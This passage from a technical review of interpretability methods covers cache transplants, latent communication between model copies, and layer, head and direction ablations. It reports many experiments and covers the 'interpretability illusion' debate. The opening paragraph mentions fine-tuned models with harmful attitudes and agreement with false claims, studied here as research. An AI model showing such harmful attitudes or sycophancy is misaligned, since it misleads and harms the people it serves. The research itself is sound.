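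To find out which positions mattered, Loos and Eberle exchanged the cache one token at a time and measured how close the model's predictions came to those of the other model. In Qwen2.5, the predictions for several behaviours moved sharply toward the other model's at a few tokens in the system prompt, including the pieces of the name "Qwen", and in the chat template. The user's request added little. The predictions jumped again at the template tokens just before the answer, most of all for harmful attitudes and agreement with false claims. In Qwen3.5-4B, which had no system prompt, nearly all of the shift came at those last tokens. All these tokens were the same in every training example, so training could store a general change there. However, the measure compares predictions on a fixed text, and a shift in predictions need not change what the model writes.

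Whether the fine-tuned cache was necessary depended heavily on the learning rate used in training. At the main rate, $10^{-5}$, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it received the base model's cache. At $10^{-4}$, 64% of its answers stayed in German, and at $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 86% did. At all three rates, the fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German at least 78% of the time. The cache was therefore still sufficient at the higher rates but no longer necessary, because the new weights could produce German without it.

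The effect was stronger when all the weights were trained at a high learning rate. The fine-tuned model answered in German almost every time, but its cache made the base model do so only 21% of the time. All these models produced similar outputs, yet a necessity test on the cache would have given opposite results for the first and the last.

### Does a relayed cache help because of what is in it?

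Some systems pass caches between models. In LatentMAS, several copies of a model work on a problem in turn, and each passes its cache to the next instead of writing a message. Its developers reported an average gain of 2.8% over a version that used text, and credited it to the "latent thoughts" in the cache. But the receiving model also has the question in its own prompt, so it might do just as well by rereading the question.

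In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) kept the receiver and its prompt fixed and changed only the cache it received. The most important replacement was a cache from a different question. This cache is as well formed as the right one, so the swap keeps any general benefit of receiving a cache and removes only the match with the question.

They first needed a task that the receiver could not do alone. The sender saw four made-up facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver saw only a question that gave one of the signal words and asked which of four names went with it. They compared this with benchmarks where the receiver had everything it needed, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For Qwen3-8B, the share of correct answers was:

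| Cache given to the receiver | Made-up facts | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| From the same question | 100% | 75.2% |
| From a different question | 11.1% | 74.8% |
| Same format, but irrelevant facts | 24.3% | – |
| All zeros | 1.8% | 60.5% |
| Random numbers with matching mean and spread | – | 0% |

The content of the cache clearly mattered for the made-up facts. When the cache came from a different question, accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, because about 64% of answers followed the wrong set of facts.

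On MedQA, the right cache scored 14.7 points higher than zeros. The cache from a different question did almost as well as the right one, so nearly all of that gap came from the damage that zeros do. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and seven tests of this kind, Cheng and colleagues bounded the advantage of the right cache below 2.8 points, a threshold they took from LatentMAS's own claim. They detected an advantage in only one test, of 1.5 points on school mathematics. In Mistral-Nemo-12B they detected none, but the data were too noisy to establish the same bound.

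The results with made-up facts show that the relay can carry information between copies of Qwen3-8B, so the MedQA result does not mean that the cache was empty. On MedQA, the receiver needed little from the cache because it could work from the question in its own prompt.

A receiver that needed the information did not always get it from the cache. Cheng and colleagues tested two other systems on the made-up facts. KVComm relays only some layers, 11 of 36 in this test, and its receiver got 31.6% right with the right cache and 22.6% with one from a different question. C2C uses a trained network to translate one model's cache for another. Its receiver got 23.0% right with the right cache, 22.7% with the wrong one and 6.0% with zeros. The right cache left this receiver no better than guessing, so its 17-point lead over zeros does not show that the facts got through. Both receivers answered almost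 perfectly when the facts were in their prompts. Cheng and colleagues tested only one configuration of each system, on made-up facts, and do not claim that C2C's published gains on other tasks are false.

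## Ablating layers, heads and directions

Masks and transplants change the stored state that later tokens can attend to, while an ablation changes the computation that produces this state. To ablate a component, such as a layer or an attention head, the researcher replaces its output and runs the rest of the model on the result.

### What a researcher can remove

Each layer adds to the residual stream twice. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write this as

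$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l, \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

where $h_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$, $a_l$ is the attention output and $m_l$ is the feed-forward output. Removing the whole layer means setting $h_{l+1} = h_l$. Setting only $a_l$ to zero leaves the feed-forward block running, but on a stream that lacks the attention output.

The attention output is a sum over heads. In GPT-2-small, each of the 12 heads produces 64 numbers, $z_h$. The layer joins these into one list of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$. If $W_O^{(h)}$ is the block of columns that multiplies head $h$'s numbers, then

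$$a_l = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

and removing a head means dropping one term from the sum.

A researcher can also remove a single direction from the residual stream, for instance one that a probe uses to tell French prompts from English ones. If $v$ is a vector of length one along that direction, then $h \cdot v$ measures how far $h$ extends along it, and

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

is what remains. For $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. To remove a subspace, the researcher picks perpendicular unit vectors that span it and subtracts the part of $h$ along each.

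### What to put in its place

A component has no "off" setting, so the researcher has to choose a replacement for its output, and each choice answers a different question.

| Replacement | Value in place of $A(x)$, the output on prompt $x$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ over a set of prompts | What happens if it adds its usual output whatever the prompt? |
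| Resampled value | $A(X')$ for a random prompt $X'$ | What happens if it responds to an unrelated prompt? |
| Matched control | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is $x$ with one thing changed | What happens if it misses only that change? |
| Optimised constant | $a^*$, defined below | How well can the model do without any prompt-specific information from it? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between the top two rows by splitting a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part.

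The average part can matter a lot. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a language model's weights into small subcomponents and traces how they produce one prediction, the character ">". In one attention layer, ablating all but one of the traced output subcomponents lowered the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498. Ablating the remaining one essentially destroyed performance, probably because it keeps later activations at their usual size.

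The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts go into the average. If they all contain "Reply in French", the mean still carries that request, so the ablation fails to remove it. Resampling can instead introduce a different request, because the replacement value may come from a prompt that contains "Reply in German".

In 2024, Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, called this second problem spoofing, as distinct from deletion. Their remedy was to search for the constant that does the least damage:

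$$a^* = \arg\min_a \, \mathbb{E}_X\left[ L\big(M_{A=a}(X),\, M(X)\big) \right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_{A=a}(X)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the gap between them. A replacement chosen at random, independently of the prompt, can't produce a smaller average gap than the best constant. Since the best constant contains no information about the individual prompt, any extra damage from the other replacements must come from spoofing.

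Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small with sentences like the John-and-Mary ones. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the importance measured by the other methods was therefore not due to lost information. Like the mean, the optimal constant can still preserve information that all the prompts share. If every prompt asks for French, the least damaging constant would encode "French". A matched control prompt avoids this problem, and its ranking of the components had a correlation of 0.907 with that of optimal ablation, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

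The choice between replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with their means often makes less difference than these figures suggest. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school maths cut performance by about 41% with zeros and 36% with means, compared with 6% for five random heads. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that the two methods agree when average activations are close to zero. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the averages were almost zero, so both methods put in nearly the same value, and the damage they caused across grammatical tests had a correlation of at least 0.988. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero.

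An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, posted on an online forum, found that the choice between zeroing a head and setting it to its mean could reverse a conclusion. The experimenter was looking for the head that produced a feature of the layer 12 residual stream, which became active when a word or phrase was repeated. Zeroing one head lowered the feature's activation by 57%, while setting the head to its mean raised it by 7%. The mean came from the test prompts, all of which contained a repetition, so it may have preserved part of the head's response to repetition. The results therefore don't establish the natural reading, that the feature depended on the head's constant output rather than its response to the prompt. They also cover only one head in one model, and the experimenter did not try a matched control.

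The choice of replacement value matters more when a researcher keeps a few components and replaces all the others, as in a sufficiency test, than when only those few are replaced. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), replacing the components that seemed to matter with zeros, means or resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When everything else was replaced instead, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros also remove the components that push against the prediction, which makes the retained ones look more sufficient than they are.

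### Removing one layer at a time

The usual layer sweep removes each layer in turn and plots the damage. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark did this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), using GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and a million tokens of ordinary text. Removing the first layer ruined the model's predictions, spreading probability over many tokens. Removing a middle layer usually left the most likely next token unchanged. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that only the first layer was crucial.

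The additions in the equations explain why the middle layers are so dispensable. Unrolled over $L$ layers, they give

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

If a researcher removes layer 8, everything that layers 0 to 7 wrote passes unchanged into layer 9. Suppose information about the language reaches the full stop after "Reply in French" at layer 4. It is still in the full stop's residual stream at layer 9, where the answer position can read it. The removal eliminates only what layer 8 would have added and what later layers would have computed from that addition.

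That second loss tends to be larger for early layers. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) points out that removing a layer changes the input of every layer above it, so removing a shallow layer should do more harm than removing a deep one.

Early layers also do work that almost any behaviour needs. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that Llama2-7B assembles words from their pieces at layer 1. Across twelve models, this took 1 to 5 layers in those with rotary position encoding and 5 to 10 in those that learn a vector for each position. Lad and colleagues suggest treating the first layer as an extension of the embedding table. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), zeroing the first layer's feed-forward output at the opening token of LLaMA3 8B prevented attention sinks from forming at any depth.

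In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranks the first feed-forward block highest for factual recall whether the replacement is zero, the mean or the value from another prompt, so the importance of early layers isn't just a side effect of using zeros.

If a model stops answering in French when layer 0 is removed, it may have lost the language instruction, or it may no longer be able to process text at all. Testing it on a second task helps to tell which. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) shows how broad the damage can be in Falcon-H1, a hybrid model. Removing the recurrent components from the first third of its layers lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, from 56.8% to 25.5%, about what guessing would give. Removing them from the last third lowered it only to 53.8%.

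### Combinations that a single-layer sweep misses

As with masks, removing layers one at a time does not test combinations. If layers 8 and 14 can each bring the language to the answer position, both may look dispensable in the sweep, even though the model needs at least one of them.

Some researchers therefore remove layers cumulatively. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applies this method to Mamba, a recurrent architecture without attention, on another version of the John-and-Mary task. At each step the researchers removed the layer whose absence lowered accuracy least, and they could remove about half the layers with little loss of accuracy. GPT-2-small was similarly robust. This shows that one particular half of the layers was unnecessary for one task, but another half might include a pair like the one above.

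The layers' positions relative to one another also matter. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) tests LLaDA-8B, which writes by filling in hidden tokens instead of working from left to right. The model kept 94% of its original accuracy on school maths when eight non-adjacent layers were skipped, but only 40% when the eight could include adjacent layers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy collapsed when the skipped block of layers spanned layer 6, but that the model tolerated skipping blocks above layer 25.

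### Removing a layer only at earlier tokens

An ordinary layer-ablation sweep removes a layer at every position, so its results combine two effects. Removing the layer may change cached information that later tokens use, or it may impair next-token prediction at the last position. Only the first effect concerns the state that the model carries forward.

Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer of Llama 3.1 70B at every position up to a chosen token, kept it at later positions, and measured only those later positions. Skipping the layer could therefore affect the measurements only through the keys and values at earlier positions. On ten school maths problems, skipping a layer in the second half of the network hardly changed the computation at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. When they skipped a layer at every position, the late layers were about as important for the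 model's predictions as the early ones.

In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, replacing one token's residual vector at one layer with an average over many examples affected the answer to a simple arithmetic prompt only up to about the middle of the network. Both results suggest that later tokens get most of the information they use from the lower half, which fits the small losses that Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues saw when they put filler in the top layers of the cache. The sample is small and mostly maths, so the boundary may lie elsewhere for an instruction about language.

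### Removing the wrong thing

Head ablation is easy to implement incorrectly. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found a mistake in an existing program meant to zero one head of GPT-2 small. The program zeroed 64 of the attention block's 768 output numbers, a different 64 for each head. But the output matrix had already mixed the heads together, so zeroing the first 64 numbers removed a small part of every head's contribution and left the other 704 numbers of the first head's contribution untouched. The program should have zeroed the head's 64 numbers before the output matrix, where each head's numbers are still separate.

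Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads. The prompts listed four common words and then repeated the first three, so the model had to supply the fourth. For each head, Huang measured how much the log-probability of the right word fell. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. The faulty version is hard to notice because it runs without an error and produces a plausible ranking.

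*HydraHead* (2026) warns that the low precision of bf16, a common 16-bit number format, can give distinct heads identical scores, so it uses the more precise fp16.

Another error is to read one quantity and change another. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of Mamba, whose software returns each block's output separately from the stream that entered the block. A probe trained on the entering stream is one block behind. The difference is about 31% of the true stream's length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. In Pythia's software, the last entry in the list of hidden states has already gone through the final rescaling, so it isn't the vector that ablating the last layer changes.

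Unit tests can catch most of these mistakes. Huang's tests check that the intervention zeroes the chosen head's 64 numbers and leaves the other 704 inputs to the output matrix unchanged, and that the original output returns once the intervention is switched off.

### Comparing with random heads

Even a correct ablation needs a baseline, because removing almost any five heads might do some harm. Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the word lists and tested them on the other half, so that noise in the first half could not inflate the result. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029. Four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, so Huang also drew 1,000 random sets that matched the chosen five in heads per layer but excluded them. Their average was 0.051, and no set in either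 control had an average effect as large as that of the chosen heads.

It is less clear whether the five heads matter for copying in particular. Huang ran the same ablations on simple addition, where GPT-2 small's accuracy was 0% before and after, but the log-probability of the right answer could still fall. Ablating the five heads had a larger effect on copying than on addition, by 0.139 nats, but about 8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference. In a rerun with more examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The heads are necessary for full performance on the copying task, but they may just be useful for predicting text in general. Huang ablated heads only by zeroing them, which may have exaggerated their importance.

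### A deleted direction can leave the information behind

To test a direction, researchers usually train a probe on a layer, delete the direction the probe uses, and check whether the model still does the task. If it does, they often conclude that the model didn't use the information the probe detected. Jiang objects that the deletion may not have removed that information.

Suppose a layer stores the choice of language twice, as $h = (y, y)$, where $y$ is 1 for French and 0 for English, and a probe reads the first number. Deleting the direction the probe reads leaves $(0, y)$, so that probe fails, but a new one can recover $y$ exactly from the second number. The French answer disappears if the rest of the model reads the first number, and nothing changes if it reads the second. The information is still available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needed it.

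The check is to train a new probe on the activations after the deletion. Jiang did this with small four-layer networks of several designs, including transformers, Mamba models and older recurrent networks. The three tasks were to track whether a string had so far contained an odd or even number of ones, to combine a series of permutations, and to count open brackets. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the old one's. For a transformer counting brackets, accuracy was 100% before and after the deletion.

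According to the main text, deleting the direction reduced performance by at most 4.9% on the parity and permutation tasks, but an appendix gives drops of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on parity. On the bracket task, deleting the direction reduced accuracy by about a third. Jiang argues that none of these losses, small or large, is evidence for or against the direction being necessary.

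The direction itself can also be a poor choice. Probes are often trained on rescaled activations, and converting a probe's direction back to the original scale can give one along which the real activations barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model with 130 million parameters, activations varied no more along the parity direction than along a random one. With so little variance to remove, it is unsurprising that deleting the direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%.

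### Erasing until no probe succeeds

Jiang's alternative is a procedure that other researchers introduced in 2020 under the name iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe and delete its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what is left and delete that direction too.
3. Repeat until no probe does better than chance, or until a fixed limit.
4. Delete all the collected directions while the model runs and measure its accuracy.
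5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions.

The last step matters because a layer of the small networks has only 128 dimensions and the limit was 100 directions. The table shows part of the results, with each row averaged over four networks. The last two columns give the share of above-chance accuracy that the network lost.

| Task and model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy afterwards (chance) | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
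|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 86% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18% (17%) | 98% | 2% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31% (9%) | 93% | 59% |
| Brackets, GRU | 100 | 38% (9%) | 90% | 64% |

The test succeeded in both Mamba-2 rows. After the deletions, no linear probe could find the information and the network failed, while random deletions of the same size did almost nothing. In the bracket task, most of the damage to the GRU could have come from deleting so much of the layer, so Jiang also compares all the models after only 32 deletions. The transformer then lost 83% with the probe's directions and 4% with random ones. The result was weaker for the LSTM, an older recurrent network like the GRU, which lost 57% and 28%.

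The LSTM's parity result has a different problem, which is that the deletions left the information largely in place. After 100 deletions, a new probe still read the parity correctly 86% of the time. The random control shows that the network depended on those particular directions, but by the argument from the two-number example, it doesn't show that the network needed the information itself. Only 3 of the 15 combinations of task and model reached chance in every run.

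The choice of layer also limits what the parity and permutation tests show. Nearly all of them used the last layer, after which the network only rescales the vector and reads off the answer. If the parity were gone from that vector, the network could no longer answer correctly. These tests are therefore better evidence about the erasure method than about how the networks work. In one Mamba network, for example, 23 deletions reduced the probe's accuracy on parity to 51.4%, but the network still answered as well as before, so the erased vector must have kept the parity in some form that a linear probe could not detect.

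Information is harder to erase from larger models. In models with 768 dimensions per layer, the procedure reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs, even when it could erase up to 256 directions. On parity, the transformer Pythia-160M lost 71% of its accuracy, compared with 2% when random directions were erased, but the losses varied widely between runs. On brackets it lost 92%, but it also lost 42% when random directions were erased.

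Deleting the probe's direction at one layer at a time also gave results that did not match the probes' accuracy. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, a probe read the bracket count best at the last layer, with 99% accuracy, but deleting its direction there lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The same kind of deletion four layers earlier lowered it by 46%.

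## From a necessary part to a carrier

A model may stop answering in French when a researcher removes an attention head, even if that head never held the request for French. The head may support all of the model's processing, or only determine which positions later tokens attend to, as the operand's name did in Wu and Shomali's programs. Removing it may also give the later layers vectors unlike any they normally receive, so that they fail for reasons unrelated to what the head contributed.

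In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a researcher tested how far additional evidence could narrow this down. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the prompts covered five kinds of simple computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of a number such as whether it is prime, dates, and clock times. The researcher zeroed one head at a time, at every token, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. A head scored well if zeroing it harmed one kind of question more than any other. The researcher kept the five highest-scoring heads for each model and kind of question.

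With factual questions as a sixth kind, there were 18 of these sets, and 13 mainly harmed their own kind of question. Mistral's arithmetic set did not, since zeroing it worsened performance by 0.951 nats on arithmetic and 0.953 on another kind of question. Zeroing one head alone, in the first layer, worsened performance by 0.877 nats on arithmetic and almost exactly as much elsewhere. If the experiment had tested only arithmetic, that head would have looked like an arithmetic head.

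### Restoring a head in the same prompt

This work used four kinds of evidence: necessity, decodability, repair within the same prompt, and transfer to a different prompt.

Decodability did little to distinguish the chosen heads from random ones. A simple probe on the combined output of a set of five chosen heads could identify the kind of question in the prompt with 76% to 93% accuracy, but probes on random heads from the same layers were at least as accurate.

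For the repair test, the researcher zeroed a head everywhere and then restored its original output at either the prompt tokens or the answer tokens. Restoring it at every token would undo the ablation, so a successful repair shows at which tokens the model needs the head but not what the head contributes. In Qwen, head 12 of layer 23 mattered most for arithmetic. Restoring it at the answer repaired all the damage, and restoring it at the prompt repaired 2%. Zeroing it also changed correct answers to wrong ones about as often on other questions (10.0%) as on arithmetic (9.2%), so the head probably supports answers more generally.

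Other heads showed the opposite pattern. In Llama, restoring head 5 of layer 0 at the prompt repaired all the damage to questions about digits, while restoring it at the answer repaired none. Such a head is a better candidate for carrying the requested operation because it acts before the answer begins.

### Moving the operation to another prompt

Suppose the recipient prompt asks what time it is three hours before 5:00 and the donor asks what time it is three hours after. The answers are 2:00 and 8:00. If a head holds the choice between adding and subtracting, copying its output from the donor should change the recipient's answer from 2:00 to 8:00. The researcher counted a transfer as successful only if the model's preferred answer changed, since a small shift in probability could have many causes.

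The transfer also had to have a larger effect than four controls, similar to those for cache transplants: a donor with the same operation as the recipient but a different context, a donor with a different operation but the same answer, the recipient's own output, and random changes of the same size.

In Qwen, zeroing the five chosen heads did 1.875 nats of damage on clock-time questions and at most 0.486 on any other kind. Restoring the leading head, head 0 of layer 0, in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the donor's answer by 1.209 nats. But copying from another subtraction prompt raised that donor's answer by 1.338 nats, and implausible answers rose too. A head in the first layer can attend only to embedded tokens, so its output is a blend of the prompt's words. Copying it brought in much of the donor prompt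 but nothing specific to addition.

None of the heads that did their work in the prompt passed the transfer test:

| Model and questions | Part copied | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in the donor's answer, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | layer 0, head 0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.210 |
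| Llama, comparison | layer 6, head 4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | all five heads | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | layer 8, head 1 | 95% | +0.126 |
| Mistral, comparison | all five heads | 83% | +0.088 |

The last row shows why the same-answer control is needed. Copying the five heads lowered the share of questions on which Mistral ranked the right answer first from 73.0% to 64.5%. Copying them from a donor with the same answer lowered it from 72.5% to 60.0%, so the copied state disrupted the model whether or not the donor had a different answer.

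Some of these heads were poor candidates for the transfer test. They counted as decodable because a probe could tell what general kind of question the prompt contained, but the test needs a head that holds the specific operation. A probe on Mistral's comparison head was right only 4% of the time about which of five comparisons the prompt asked for, when guessing would give about 20%. On the date head it was right 56% of the time, but the appendix lists only two kinds of date question, so guessing would give about 50%. A better probe might find more, but these heads may have held no specific operation to transfer.

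The full test with matched controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 questions per kind. The results for heads lack a full set of error bars.

### What the positive controls allow

A transfer test that never succeeds may be unable to detect a transfer, so the researcher tried it on states that were known to work. One was a function vector, a direction averaged from worked examples of a task. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate on a comparison from 26.7% to 80.0%. The rate stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The head transfers were tested under this harder condition, because every recipient prompt asked for its own operation.

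For a second control, the researcher trained a two-layer transformer three times, from different random starts, to add and subtract while keeping only the last digit. All three versions learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the operation compactly at the token that named it. In that version, the intervention raised the share of answers that followed the new operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random change. This shows that an intervention can, in principle, override an explicit request. But the state was in the residual stream of a toy model, while the main tests examined the output of attention heads in much larger models.

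The researcher also looked for a portable operation in Qwen's residual stream, using problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$. A probe could easily tell plus from minus. Adding the direction that separated them produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 attempts each way, which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. One way, the intervention barely affected the output, so that result is weaker evidence.

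Even a sensitive transfer test can miss a carrier, because a carrier doesn't have to work in another prompt. A head might hold "add" in a form that other heads can use only when their own signals also indicate "add". After a transplant, those heads would still signal "subtract", so the transfer could fail. A successful transfer would therefore be strong evidence of a carrier, but these failures don't rule one out.

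### Searching for the smallest sufficient set

A single head may be too small a unit to test. One can instead start with the full cache, which must be sufficient, and find out how much can be left out before the transplant fails. Khadangi (2026) describes such a search in an appendix to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*. The paper argues that a model's first-person statements do not show that anyone is having an experience, and proposes a theory of which physical processes could be conscious. Khadangi writes that the experiments are no evidence that the models are conscious. The search can be judged without the theory, because it is an ordinary transplant repeated over many sets of layers.

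For each prompt, Khadangi took the model's two likeliest next tokens and made two runs, forcing one token in each. Both runs then continued with the same text. Because they also shared the prompt, any difference in their later predictions came from the forced token. Khadangi measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions. The next step was to copy some layers' cache entries from one run to the other and measure the difference again. If $J_{\text{before}}$ and $J_{\text{after}}$ are the two measurements, the share of the effect that the transplant recovers is

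$$R = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{after}}}{J_{\text{before}}}$$

with values outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off at its ends.

Trying every possible set of layers would take too long, so Khadangi divided the cache into groups of neighbouring layers and tested combinations of groups. A set qualified if it recovered at least 80% of the effect and no smaller set inside it did. The search ran on six prompts in each of three models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. (The software for a hybrid model, Zamba2, allowed copying only of its whole state.) The size of the carrier depended on the number of groups:

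| Groups of layers | Mean fraction of layers in a smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.417 |
| 6 | 0.396 |

Part of this fall comes from dividing the layers into more groups. With two groups, a set can only contain half the layers or all of them. A mean of 0.611 over 18 prompts is consistent with one half being enough for 14 prompts and both halves being necessary for 4. With six groups, a set can be as small as a sixth of the layers, but the average set contained between two and three groups.

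The result depends on where the group boundaries fall as well as on the number of groups. Suppose a 12-layer model needs exactly layers 5 to 8. Halves split this block, so the search returns all 12 layers. Three groups of four layers fit the block exactly, and the search returns 4 layers. Four groups of three split it again and give 6, while six groups of two give 4. Wu and Shomali's fixed groups had the same problem in Mistral-7B. Shifting the boundaries, as well as changing the number of groups, would show how much of a result comes from the boundaries' positions.

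"Smallest" here means only that no group can be dropped from the set. Another set with fewer layers might also pass. For example, if layers 1 to 4 together recover 80% and layer 9 alone does too, both sets qualify as smallest.

Khadangi found a qualifying set for all 18 prompts under every division, as expected, because copying all the groups reproduces the donor's cache. Sets found with different numbers of groups shared, on average, 64% to 71% of their combined layers. The choice of layers was therefore fairly stable, but not stable enough to identify exact layers. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% generally enlarged the sets.

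The search tests only sufficiency, so it doesn't show whether the original run needed these layers. It also covers only information about which of two tokens the model had just produced. An instruction such as "Reply in French" could be in other layers.

### When a direction does more than the whole block

A search can also target single directions within layers and heads. One method is to train a direction until swapping the model's state along it changes the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that this can produce a convincing direction in a place the model doesn't seem to use.

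They studied GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary sentences. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to attend to the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between them and seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They measured what share of the model's preference for the right name disappeared, where anything over 100% means that the preference reversed:

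| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole block slightly helped the model, yet swapping one direction inside it removed nearly half the preference.

A small network shows how this can happen. From an input $x$, it computes three hidden numbers, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third does any work. To swap the state along a direction $v$ of length one, the researcher replaces the recipient's extent along $v$ with the donor's:

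$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (h_{\text{donor}} \cdot v - h \cdot v)\,v$$

With $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a recipient with $x = 1$ and a donor with $x = 5$, the swap changes the hidden numbers from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, just as if the input had been 5. Of the first two numbers, only the first differs between the runs, and only the second affects the output. Swapping both outright would give $(5, 0, 1)$ and leave the output at 1. The second number is zero for every input, so the successful swap put the network into a state that no input produces.

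The same direction would pass a necessity test. Deleting it from $(1, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output falls from 1 to 0. The network therefore seems to depend on this direction, even though the numbers that make it up contribute nothing to the normal output.

This effect can occur in GPT-2's feed-forward blocks. Each block reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so changes along at least 2,304 of its dimensions never reach the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues dropped the part of their trained direction that lay in those dimensions. That part had no effect by itself, but without it the direction removed only 13.5% of the preference instead of 46.7%. After a similar change, the direction in the residual stream still removed 127.5%, so its effect did not depend on dimensions that don't affect later computations.

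They expect to find misleading directions in most feed-forward blocks between two communicating parts of a model. They also show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to a common way of editing a fact in a model's weights. This may explain why such edits worked even in layers that did not seem to store the fact.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and see the effects as ordinary facts about the geometry of networks. Several of them had developed the method for training directions. They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in ways that its later layers ignore, and that a good direction can include some of that variation.

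They support this with the small network, where everyone agrees that the third hidden number, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, carries the input. But part of that direction lies in dimensions that the output ignores. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, the swap from 1 to 5 moved the output only to 1.8, 20% of the full change. The test would therefore have rejected the correct direction.

That figure depends on whether what remains of the direction is rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues used the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, at its original length, which is less than one. Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length one. When the remaining part is rescaled to that length, it gives an output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer. With rescaling, the test does not reject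 the correct direction, but it can't distinguish it from the misleading one.

Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because describing the hidden layer in different coordinates makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. For GPT-2, they rely on evidence from outside the test that heads and feed-forward blocks are separate units and that this block contributes little to the task.

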